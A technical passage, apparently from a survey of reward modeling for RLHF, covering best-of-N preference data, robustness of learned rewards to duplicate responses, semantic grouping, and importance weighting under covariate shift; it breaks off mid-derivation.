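*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* tested the trade-off on a synthetic problem with 16 possible responses, a known reward and separately drawn losing responses. With few comparisons, a larger $N$ gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 comparisons onward, $N=2$ matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 comparisons it led $N=8$ by up to 10%. These results support the theory, but the test weighted all pairs equally, which favors designs that make many kinds of comparison.

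A more realistic experiment used UltraFeedback prompts, responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labels from a Skywork reward model. A larger $N$ again helped when comparisons were scarce. $N=16$ with 2,048 comparisons was as accurate as $N=2$ with 8,192. A small $N$ caught up with larger values but never overtook them, so the predicted crossover did not appear. This may be because the test pairs depended less on the rare comparisons that a large $N$ removes. Best-versus-worst was more accurate than best-versus-random with little data and about as accurate with more.

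Whether $N=16$ saves money depends on how the judge picks the best response. It needed 32,768 generated responses against 16,384 for $N=2$, so it must save enough on labels to cover the cost of the extra generation. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* suggests that a tournament finds the best of $N$ with about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds, not comparisons. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, or 30,720 for the whole dataset, nearly four times as many as $N=2$ required. $N=16$ saves rater time only if picking the best of 16 takes less than four times as long as comparing two. That may be realistic for images but probably isn't for long answers.

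In three further experiments, the researchers changed the generator's distribution but kept $N=4$, with 512 best-versus-random pairs per dataset. They chose a band of scores containing 30% of the generator's responses, then rejected some samples to make responses in that band more or less common. The procedure they describe would raise the band's share to about 68% or lower it to about 8%.

On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy rose most when low-scoring responses became more common and fell substantially when high-scoring responses became more common. This fits the prediction that a safety reward model benefits from mediocre responses, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones.

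On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, making high-scoring responses more common lowered accuracy, as predicted. Making middle-scoring responses less common raised accuracy, which is harder to reconcile with the advice to generate many nearly correct solutions. The researchers explain that the generator's responses already scored about as high as the correct answers in the test. The test included only pairs in which the labeling reward model scored the correct answer at least two points above the incorrect one, because that model was often wrong about correctness.

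The UltraFeedback result was the weakest. Accuracy fell when several middle and high bands became more common and rose when they became less common, which suggests that spreading responses across the quality range helps. But the best and worst generators had similar score distributions, with the worst only slightly more concentrated. The three experiments show that the shape of the candidate distribution affects accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that between-mass can predict the best shape.

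### Choosing a design

The reference policy is a good default generator, for the usual on-policy reasons and because drawing losers from it avoids the mismatch in the trained policy. A team should consider another generator, or a mixture, if the responses it most needs to tell apart have similar quantiles. Before paying raters, it can check for this by scoring a few hundred candidates with an existing reward model. For safety, changing the generator may mean deliberately including weaker responses, even though they lower the dataset's average quality.

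Ordinary pairs ($N=2$, with a rater choosing the winner) are best when the size of the reward differences matters, for example when a product weighs quality against cost. They preserve information about how often people disagree, which selection by a single judge discards. They also suit teams with plenty of cheap labels, since they gain little from a larger $N$.

If labels are scarce and picking the best of several responses is quick, an $N$ of 4 or more makes sense. For small datasets, best-versus-worst is preferable because it gave higher accuracy. With more data, best-versus-random loses little or no accuracy and gives the reward model more varied losers. Drawing the loser separately gives the most predictable reward, but at $N=4$ a fifth of the recorded winners would be worse than their losers, which is hard to accept in a dataset that others will reuse.

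DPO is attractive when a team only needs a trained policy, since it avoids fitting a separate reward model. The team should record the reference policy and $\beta$ along with the data, because calculating the implicit reward requires both.

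## Handling duplicates and deciding what counts as one response

Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words, so almost any sample of responses contains near-duplicates. Whether each wording counts as a separate response can change the learned reward.

In the earlier example, A ranks first when the generator produces responses A, B and C equally often. Now suppose the generator has four wordings of A, four of B and one of C, and produces the nine strings equally often. Raters don't care about the wording, so their preferences among A, B and C stay the same. But C's share falls from 1/3 to 1/9, which is below the 1/7 at which the order changes, so B moves into first place with a weighted win rate of 0.533 to A's 0.522.

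Adding copies of a response gives comparisons against it more weight. This helps whichever responses do well in those comparisons, and doesn't necessarily help the copied response. Since B beats A, B also ranks first in a pool with six copies of A and one each of B and C.

### Red buses, cats and cloned candidates

A related problem arises in economists' models of how people choose. A common model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to a fixed value for that option. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a traveler is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The model keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, so it gives each of the three options a probability of one third. In reality, the traveler would still drive half the time and split the other half between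 the two buses.

The property behind this error is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives a similar example with text, in which "feline" is added to the messages "dog" and "cat". It argues that RLHF relies on models that satisfy IIA, although people's preferences over text violate it. Suppose half of raters want "dog" and the other half are equally happy with "cat" or "feline". If they pick the best of all three messages, "dog" wins half the time and the other two win a quarter each. An IIA model fitted to these choices values "dog" twice as much as "cat" and predicts that "dog" would win 67% of direct comparisons between them, but the true figure is 50%.

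Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, built a correction into a model of how people choose paths for a robot. The standard model makes a path's probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its reward. Their model, LESS, also divides by how many similar paths are available:

$$P(\xi) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}$$

Here $s$ measures the similarity of two paths' features. With one path to the left of an obstacle and three near-identical ones to the right, all four equally good, LESS predicts that people go left half the time, while the standard model predicts a quarter.

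In an online study, 47.5% of people who chose between one good path on each side went left. When 37 other people saw two extra paths on the right, 41% went left. The standard model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. This is evidence against the standard model, but the sample is too small to show that LESS corrects by the right amount. That amount depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance, which Bobu and colleagues set from the spread of the sampled paths instead of asking people which paths seemed alike. They also used LESS to infer people's goals from demonstrations with a robot arm. With a single demonstration, it gave more consistent inferences across different samples of alternative paths in two of three tasks, but when they pooled 12 people's demonstrations, its inferences were less consistent.

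This problem directly affects pipelines that show raters several responses at once and record the best. It doesn't arise with ordinary pairwise comparisons, because adding "feline" to the pool doesn't affect anyone's choice between "dog" and "cat". With pairs, duplicates matter only because they change how often each pair is counted in the average.

That makes the problem with pairs closer to one in voting theory. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that a voting rule should be independent of clones, which are candidates that no voter ranks anyone else between. Adding or removing a clone should not change whether a candidate outside the group wins. Borda count fails this test, and reward models fail it too because they rank responses by weighted win rate. Exact copies don't affect the Nash policy described earlier, because they can only divide a response's probability among themselves. In a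 synthetic test in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), even adding a distinct third option reversed an RLHF policy's choice between two others, but it did not change the equilibrium policy's choice.

### Weighting each response by the space around it

Procaccia and colleagues adapted the voting criterion to reward models. They represent each response as a point, such as its embedding (a vector that a language model computes from the text), and assume that each rater's rewards change only gradually with distance. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\epsilon$ such that adding a response within $\epsilon$ of an existing one changes no learned reward by more than $\delta$, and the learned rewards of those two responses differ by at most $\delta$. The definition assumes enough comparisons to know every win rate, because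 with fewer comparisons, the labels on a near-duplicate add useful information.

They show that the standard fit fails with a population of three groups. Response a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. With equal sampling, a has the highest average win rate, 0.53, and b has 0.50. Adding an exact copy of c lowers a's average to 0.51 and raises b's to 0.54, because b beats c more often than a does. This reverses their order, so at least one reward must change by a fixed amount, however close the copy is to c. Merging exact copies would fix this case but not near-copies, because a merging rule can narrowly miss them.

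Their solution gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response:

$$w(y) = \frac{\text{volume of the region nearest to } y}{\text{volume of the whole space}}$$

Training then multiplies the loss for each pair by the two responses' weights. The reward model still ranks responses by weighted win rate, but the weights now come from $w$ instead of the candidate distribution.

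For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and three responses sit at its corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The region nearest to (1, 0) is the bottom right quarter of the square. A diagonal divides the rest equally between the other two responses. The table shows what happens when a near-duplicate of the third response appears at (0.9, 1).

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
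|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

If every string had equal weight, the near-duplicates' combined share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. With the weighting used here, it rises only from 0.375 to 0.420, and the increase shrinks to zero as the new response approaches the old one. This is why the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, as Procaccia and colleagues prove.

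### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated the raters. For each comparison, they drew two topics at random from food, art and romance and had the model write a description focused on each. A second dataset added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about food from a third to about half. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

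The topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art under the standard fit, but the average rewards for the three topics barely changed under the weighted fit.

The simulated raters' instructions explain the switch. If each rater followed its stated interests exactly, 70% would prefer romance to art, 70% art to food, and 60% food to romance. Under these preferences, food tends to lose to art and beat romance, so doubling food's share of the descriptions would raise art's weighted win rate from 0.50 to 0.55 and lower romance's from 0.53 to 0.50.

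The study shows that the weighted fit can work with real embeddings and only one comparison per response, conditions the theory doesn't cover. But it used one prompt, simulated raters with cyclic preferences, and descriptions focused on assigned topics. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would probably be more balanced, and that they don't know how common harmful duplicates are in practice.

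The unit cube may also be a poor fit for the embeddings. They reduced the embeddings to 1,500 dimensions with principal component analysis, which centers every coordinate on zero, then computed weights over the cube. If the cube runs from 0 to 1 in each dimension, as the square does, practically every response lies outside it. Reversing an axis would then change the weights, even though the direction of each axis is arbitrary. Results were also stable in a different space, which kept each coordinate within a factor of two of an observed value, so the finding doesn't depend on the cube alone.

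### Dividing weight fairly between near-duplicates

In the square, the new response gets 94% of the weight it shares with its neighbor. At (0.99, 1) it would get over 99%, but if the two responses coincided exactly, each would get half. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) criticizes this jump and the dependence on an arbitrary choice of space.

The uneven split does little harm if raters value both responses equally and labels are plentiful, because other responses' rewards depend on the pair's combined weight. With few labels, the split nearly discards the comparisons involving one of the two responses. It also allows manipulation, since someone can take almost all of a response's weight by adding a near-copy of it.

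Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead draw a ball of radius $r$ around each response and divide the volume covered by the balls among the responses. They split any region where balls overlap equally among the responses whose balls contain it. A response's weight is its share of the total covered volume. In the square example with $r = 0.3$, each of the three original responses starts with a weight of 1/3. After the near-duplicate is added, the two isolated responses have 0.31 each and the two neighbors have 0.19 each.

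This removes the need to choose a bounded space, but it corrects for duplicates only if the radius is neither too small nor too large. With a radius so small that no balls overlap, every string gets equal weight and the duplicates keep their full influence. With a radius so large that all the balls nearly coincide, every string again gets nearly equal weight. The useful range between these extremes depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a radius three times the distance between two responses makes their balls overlap by 79%. In 1,500 dimensions, the same ratio gives an overlap of less than a billionth, so the two responses would share almost no weight.

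No rule can satisfy symmetry, exactly preserve a cluster's total weight and always give close neighbors similar weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer consider one isolated response and a tight cluster of three. If clones exactly share the weight of the response they copy, the cluster gets 1/2 in total. When its members are equally far apart, symmetry gives each 1/6. If two of them then move much closer together, they count as clones of each other and get 1/8 each, while the third gets 1/4. The third has twice the weight of each of the others, however close together all three are. Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method avoids this conflict by not preserving the cluster's total exactly.

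### The embedding becomes the new base measure

Procaccia and colleagues also prove that their weighted fit approximates the result of the standard fit on a dataset containing every point in the space, with the nearest observed response standing in for each missing one. The base measure is then volume in the embedding space, so how much each response counts depends on the choice of embedding rather than on the generator.

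Changing the embedding can change which response ranks first, even in one dimension. Suppose an embedding places A, B and C at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.95 on a line from 0 to 1. The region nearest to C starts at 0.875, so C's weight is 0.125. That is below 1/7, so B ranks first. Squaring every coordinate keeps all points in the same order and loses no information, but it moves B and C to 0.64 and 0.9025. C's weight rises to 0.229, and A now ranks first, although the responses and the raters' choices are the same.

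Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make the general argument for systems that flag data as abnormal when their probability density is low. If an invertible function $f$ relabels the points of a continuous space, the density changes according to

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

in one dimension. Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises it. They prove that, under mild conditions, some relabeling gives every point any density one likes, as long as the desired densities are continuous and stay above a positive minimum. A point's density alone therefore says little about the thing that the point represents.

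The ratio of two densities avoids this problem because relabeling divides both by the same factor, so the earlier rewards based on winners' and losers' distributions don't depend on coordinates. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that a ratio requires choosing a background distribution. If the background is a language model, the number of wordings it produces for each answer matters again. Developers therefore have to choose between volume, which depends on the coordinates, and a model's probabilities, which depend on how it tends to phrase answers.

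Philosophers and statisticians have long debated the same difficulty in the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. Suppose a drink contains wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. If every value of that ratio is equally likely, the probability that it is at most 2 is 5/8. If every value of the ratio of water to wine is equally likely instead, that probability is 15/16. In 1889, Joseph Bertrand posed a similar problem, asking how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Three natural ways of drawing the chord give probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2.

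The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, so the answer must not depend on details the problem leaves open. Bertrand's problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position. Jaynes showed that only the distribution that gives 1/2 stays the same when the circle shrinks or moves.

For responses, the natural invariance is to rewording, so an answer's total weight shouldn't depend on how many ways there are to phrase it. This rules out giving every string equal weight, but it doesn't determine how much weight different answers should get, because no rewording turns "Cyril Ramaphosa" into "Jacob Zuma". Berriaud and Wattenhofer cite a theorem that helps once a distance between responses is fixed. In most spaces, at most one measure, up to scale, gives all balls of the same radius the same volume. The main choice is therefore the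 distance, which they leave to the practitioner.

### Grouping by meaning

Some choices are still easier to defend than others. Grouping responses by meaning has a clear rationale, and researchers already do it to measure how uncertain a language model is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and adds up the probabilities within each group. It then computes the entropy over meanings:

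$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

where $c$ is a group of answers. If a model writes "Cyril Ramaphosa" 40% of the time, "It's Cyril Ramaphosa" 40% of the time and "Jacob Zuma" 20% of the time, the entropy over strings is 1.05 nats, but the entropy over meanings is only 0.50.

Two answers are usually treated as having the same meaning if each entails the other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the procedure, which compares each new answer with the existing groups and starts a new group if none matches. The test suits short factual answers better than long ones. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives two correct descriptions of heating ice that fail the test because they present the information in a different order. Two answers can also fail if one includes an extra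 correct detail.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a human rater's groups with those produced by a language-model judge, a smaller entailment classifier and embedding clusters. The automated methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement with the rater, which is good enough to find obvious duplicates but too low to trust every boundary. Softer methods avoid boundaries by connecting similar answers in a graph and letting similarity spread along the links. They still need a setting for how far it spreads, which is the same problem as choosing the radius of a ball.

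Grouping alone doesn't correct the reward. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of wordings with the same meaning, so the four wordings of A would together still have 4/9 of the weight. To remove the effect of duplicates, a team must also reweight the groups, for example by giving each group the same weight and dividing it among its members. The result then depends on how finely the responses are grouped. If a judge counts "food" and "restaurants" as separate meanings, equal weighting reproduces the imbalance in the Paris study.

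### Grouping by how people value responses

Responses with the same meaning aren't always interchangeable to raters. People may strongly prefer a kind refusal to a curt one, even if both convey the same information. Changing one digit in a medication dose may also make a response dangerous while hardly moving its embedding. In that case, rewards don't change gradually with embedding distance, and the guarantee of Procaccia and colleagues no longer applies.

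A more direct approach treats two responses as clones if they have the same win rate against every other response. This definition doesn't depend on an embedding, and merging such responses can't hide a difference that affects the reward model. But equal rewards alone don't make two responses clones. For example, when the generator produces A and B 45% of the time each, their rewards are 1.07 and 1.13, but A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C only 60% of the time. Merging A and B because their rewards are similar would erase the difference that determines which of them ranks first.

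The drawback of this definition is that it needs a win rate for every pair, and estimating a win rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 comparisons at 95% confidence. A practical compromise is to group responses by meaning, then collect extra labels on a few groups to check that raters treat their members alike.

A team should also ask where the duplicates came from. If an answer is common because the policy being trained often gives it, its frequency is useful information about where the reward model needs to be accurate. If it is common because someone merged overlapping datasets or sampled ten models from the same family, there is little reason to let its frequency affect the ranking. In that case, the team should keep every copy's labels, pool them to estimate the group's win rates more precisely, and reduce only the group's total weight.

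## Deciding whether to reweight: what covariate-shift theory says

Weights on comparisons can correct the data's distribution as well as limit the influence of duplicates. If a team has labels on one model's responses but needs a reward model that is accurate on another's, it can use importance weighting, which gives more weight to comparisons that are more common in use than in the data. This requires no new labels, but it makes the learned reward noisier, and the noise often outweighs the benefit.

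### The importance-weighting identity

Suppose a team has samples from a distribution $p$ and wants the average of some quantity $f$ under another distribution $q$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $p(y)$ gives

$$\sum_y q(y) f(y) = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[w(y) f(y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. The identity is exact if $p$ gives positive probability to every response that $q$ does.

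In the South African example, the reward model's average error was 0.35 on the newer model's responses and 3.35 on the older model's. A team with samples from only the newer model can estimate the older model's figure by reweighting them. The weights are 0.0625 for the cautious answer, 1 for "Cyril Ramaphosa" and 16 for "Jacob Zuma", so the weighted average is 0.15 × 1 × 1 + 0.05 × 16 × 4 = 3.35. But "Jacob Zuma" contributes 3.2 of that total and makes up only 5% of the samples on average. More than a third of the time, a sample of 20 responses would not include it, and the estimate would be far too low.

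If $f$ is the logistic loss on a comparison, the same identity gives a weighted training objective. This requires covariate shift in the strict sense, meaning that raters' preferences between two responses don't depend on which model wrote them.

### When weighting helps

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked out when to use these weights. If the model is misspecified and data are plentiful, the best weight is the density ratio $q/p$. Equal weights are best if the model is correct. With a moderate amount of data, the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira selects it with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

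When the model is correct, the true rewards minimize the expected loss under any weighting, so weights only add noise.

When the reward model is misspecified, reweighting can change the ranking. In the earlier example, the generator produced responses A, B and C 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the reward model ranked B first. To match equal sampling, comparisons between A and B get a weight of 0.55, and comparisons with C get 2.47. With enough data, the weighted fit gives the same rewards as equal sampling would, so A ranks first.

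Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the theory to finite samples. For a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, they show that ordinary unweighted training has an excess loss on the target of at most about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training and target distributions, which measure how precisely data from each would determine the parameters. The excess loss is large when the target depends on parameters that the training data hardly constrain. They also prove that no other method, weighted or not, can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

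The corresponding bound for weighted training is never smaller when the model is correct, and it requires a limit on the largest weight. In the example, suppose that A, B and C are equally good, so raters choose at random and Bradley–Terry holds. With many comparisons from the 45/45/10 generator, weighting then raises the expected excess loss on the target by 14%, because it gives less weight to the many comparisons that had precisely determined the reward gap between A and B.

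Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, unweighted training can converge to the wrong answer while weighted training converges to the right one. Their proof that weighting is the best possible method in the worst case covers only specially constructed problems, so the result for misspecified models is weaker than the one for correct models.

They also argue that modern models are expressive enough to be approximately correct, which would make unweighted training the sensible default. That argument is less convincing for reward models, because even a larger network has to give each response a single score, and a single score can't capture some kinds of disagreement between raters.

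### Why pairs make the weights more extreme

A comparison contains two responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive its weight for a pipeline that draws both responses independently from $\mu$ and needs a reward model for the policy $\pi$:

$$w(x,y,y') = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\mu(y' \mid x)}$$

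The prompt and label probabilities are the same in both distributions, so they cancel. Because the weight is a product, its logarithm is a sum of two log ratios, and the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs is twice the divergence between the distributions of responses.

Effective sample size measures how much precision the weights cost. It is the number of unweighted examples that would give the same precision as the weighted ones, and the usual estimate is

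$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For large samples, the effective sample size is about $1/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ times the actual sample size. In the shift from 45/45/10 to equal sampling, A and B each have a weight of 0.74 and C has a weight of 3.33. The average squared weight is 1.60, so the effective sample size is 62% of the actual one. For independently drawn pairs, the weights of the two responses multiply, which raises the average squared weight to 2.58 and lowers the effective sample size to 39% of the actual one.

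The 39% includes pairs in which the two responses are identical. These make up 41.5% of the pairs in this small example, and discarding them happens to bring the figure back to 62%. Long responses are almost never identical, so in practice the fraction for pairs is close to the square of the fraction for single responses.

### How many comparisons weighting needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence from the target to the sampling distribution. This divergence is the log ratio of target probability to sampling probability, averaged over responses drawn from the target. If it is $L$, a typical target response is about $e^L$ times rarer in the data than under the target, so a sample much smaller than $e^L$ will probably contain few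 such responses.

The table applies this rule to responses and to independently drawn pairs.

| KL divergence per response | Single responses needed | KL divergence per pair | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 3 | 2 nats | 7 |
| 2 nats | 7 | 4 nats | 55 |
| 5 nats | 148 | 10 nats | 22,000 |
| 10 nats | 22,000 | 20 nats | 485 million |

At 5 nats per response, a well-funded team could have enough comparisons. At 10 nats, it would need nearly 19 times the 26 million pairs in the Skywork collection described earlier.

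These are orders of magnitude. In the theorem, a sample of $e^{L+t}$ has an expected error of at most

$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr(\log w > L + t/2)}\right)$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root-mean-square size of $f$ under the target, and the probability is over target responses. Reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 10,000 times as many samples as the rule suggests, though Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make the bound tight. In the other direction, they prove that a much smaller sample usually fails even for a function that equals 1 everywhere, because the average weight is then likely to fall well below 1.

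Estimating rare failures takes more data because the relevant divergence is then from the target distribution restricted to the failures. If one in 1,000 of a new policy's responses is harmful, and such responses are typically 20 times rarer under the old policy, then by the rule, estimating the harmful share accurately takes about 20,000 responses. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the bounds for this case and adds a necessary and sufficient condition.

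A team can't safely use the spread of the observed weights to check whether it has enough data. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which the training distribution makes $N$ responses equally likely, but the target puts about half its probability on one of them. With a million responses, a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including that one. If it is missing, every observed weight is 0.5, so the estimated effective sample size is the full 10,000 even though the sample misses about half of the target's probability.

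They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total against a threshold such as 1%. In a test with two binomial distributions, this check showed that small samples were inadequate when the estimated variance was misleading, but it also fails in the million-response example. When both models' exact probabilities are available, the average weight can be checked too. It should be about 1, but in the million-response example it would be 0.5. An average well below 1 shows that the sample is missing responses the target produces, though an average near 1 doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate.

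### Accepting some bias for less noise

Most practical methods shrink the largest weights. Flattening raises every weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ordinary training and 1 gives full importance weighting. For independent pairs, the weighted data then behave as if each response had come from a distribution proportional to

$$\mu(y \mid x)^{1-\eta}\,\pi(y \mid x)^{\eta}$$

Flattening therefore trains the reward model for a compromise between the old distribution and the target. In the A, B, C example, setting $\eta$ to 0.5 raises the effective sample size for pairs from 39% to 84%. C's share of the compromise distribution is 19%, above the 1/7 at which the order changes, so A still ranks first. If $\eta$ is below about 0.27, C's share falls under 1/7 and B stays first. In this case, moderate flattening keeps the correction and removes most of the noise, but a team wouldn't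 know the threshold in advance.

Strong flattening removes almost all of the correction. Ackermann and colleagues used an $\eta$ of 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns a weight of 22,000 into 1.01.

Clipping lowers every weight above a chosen limit to that limit. It doesn't change the weights of ordinary comparisons, but it gives too little weight to those that are much more common under the target than in the training data. Ge and colleagues cite two settings in which clipped weights achieve the best possible worst-case error, one in nonparametric regression and the other in estimating a policy's value from another policy's data.

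Relative weights divide by a mixture of the two distributions. If $P_0$ is the training distribution of comparisons and $P_1$ is the target distribution, the weight is

$$\frac{P_1}{\alpha P_0 + (1-\alpha)P_1}$$

This cannot exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, so an $\alpha$ of 0.9 limits every weight to 10. Unlike clipping, it reduces the weights smoothly, but it also trains for a distribution between the old one and the target.

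Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, reduce variance without changing the target distribution. They train a more flexible preference model and use it to predict labels for many fresh pairs from the known reference policy. They then add the average loss on these predicted labels to the training loss and subtract the average loss on the same model's predicted labels for the pairs that raters labeled. The two terms cancel on average, but they offset some of the random variation in which pairs the raters saw. In theory, this lowers the variance when the reward model is misspecified and makes no difference in large samples when it is correct. The method improves the fit to the original distribution, so a team that needs a different target would still have to combine it with weighting.

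### Leaving out differences that don't affect raters

Importance weights depend on every difference between two policies, including those that raters ignore. Suppose the old policy begins 10% of its responses with "Sure" and the new one begins 90% of them that way, but the policies are otherwise identical and the opening doesn't affect anyone's preferences. The weights are 9 for responses with the opening and 0.11 for the rest. Reweighting then reduces the effective sample size to 12% of the actual size for single responses and 1.5% for pairs.

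*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by computing the weights from a learned summary of each input. The method trains a representation to keep the information that predicts the label, estimates the density ratio between the two distributions of representations, then fits a predictor with those weights. Inputs with the same representation get the same weight, which is the average of their original weights under the training distribution. In the example, a representation that ignores the opening would give every response a weight of 1 and restore the full sample size.

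Jiao and colleagues compared four variants on six synthetic and real datasets, and this method had the highest average accuracy. They tested it on ordinary classification, not preference data. The main risk is that the representation discards something raters care about. The relationship between representation and label can then differ between the old and new distributions, and if it does, weighting no longer corrects the shift.

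A team could get some of the same benefit by grouping responses by meaning and weighting each group by its total probability under the two policies. As with duplicates, this is safe only if raters treat the responses in each group alike.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

Even with accurate weights and plenty of data, weighting may have little effect on a large network by the end of training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a large effect early on, but almost none after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed about a test image, similar to the 78% agreement between models that differed only in their random starting point. The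 effect also faded in a language model trained to recognize paraphrases.

The shape of the logistic loss explains this. If a reward model can score every labeled winner above its loser, it can always lower the loss further by widening the gaps between their scores. If the gap for one pair can grow independently of the others, it is approximately $\ln(wt)$ after a long training time $t$, where $w$ is the pair's weight. Multiplying $w$ by 8 therefore adds only $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ to a gap that keeps growing.

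Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general result for linear models. When the model can separate the data perfectly, its parameters converge to the same direction whatever the weights are, and the weights affect only the speed of convergence. When some of the data can't be separated, the weights still determine the solution on the inseparable part.

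*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the loss function, which falls exponentially as the gap grows, and replaces it with one that falls more slowly. With a loss of one over the gap, for example, an isolated pair's gap grows as the cube root of $wt$, so multiplying the weight by 8 doubles the gap however long training lasts. In the paper's image experiments, classifiers trained with the new loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with the usual one when both losses were weighted. The drawback for a reward model is that the reward gap no longer equals the log odds that raters prefer one response.

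Regularization is another remedy. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They object that the strength of the correction then depends on a setting with no clear connection to the distribution shift. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that for a broad class of reweighting methods, including ones that update the weights during training, large models end up close to where ordinary training would take them. This holds even with regularization, if it is too weak to affect training accuracy much.

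Whether this applies to a reward model depends on how well it fits its training data. If raters give conflicting labels to the same pair, no reward function can fit all the labels, so the weights keep their effect. Most datasets have only one label per pair, though, and a large network could eventually fit every label. A team should check training accuracy. If the reward model still gets many training pairs wrong when training stops, the weights probably matter. The weights clearly mattered in the *Patterning in Practice* experiment described earlier.

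Recent results on reweighting when fine-tuning language models are also mixed. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which training examples most affected four models' willingness to decline unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of a selected 2.5% of the data, or deleting it, had effects that were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples changed the behavior much more reliably. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) chose weights by comparing the training gradients of different examples. Weights based on raw gradients made the results worse, while weights that accounted for how the optimizer rescales each gradient improved them.

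Neither study used density ratios or trained a reward model, so they don't directly test importance weighting for preference data. But they suggest that a weight's effect depends on details of training that the classical theory leaves out. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication of Byrd and Lipton's image experiment, also found that the weights mattered early in training, but it is too limited to settle the question.

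### Correcting for how the alternatives were sampled

Weighting changes how much each comparison counts. Some data need a different correction because the pipeline's choice of alternatives depended on which response won. The economist Daniel McFadden derived this correction in 1978 for studies of where households choose to live. A household might choose among thousands of homes, so researchers keep the chosen home and sample a few others to compare it with.

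Let $D$ be the resulting set and $\pi(D \mid i)$ the probability of building that set if option $i$ was the one chosen. If people choose from the full set with probability proportional to $e^{r(i)}$, Bayes' rule gives

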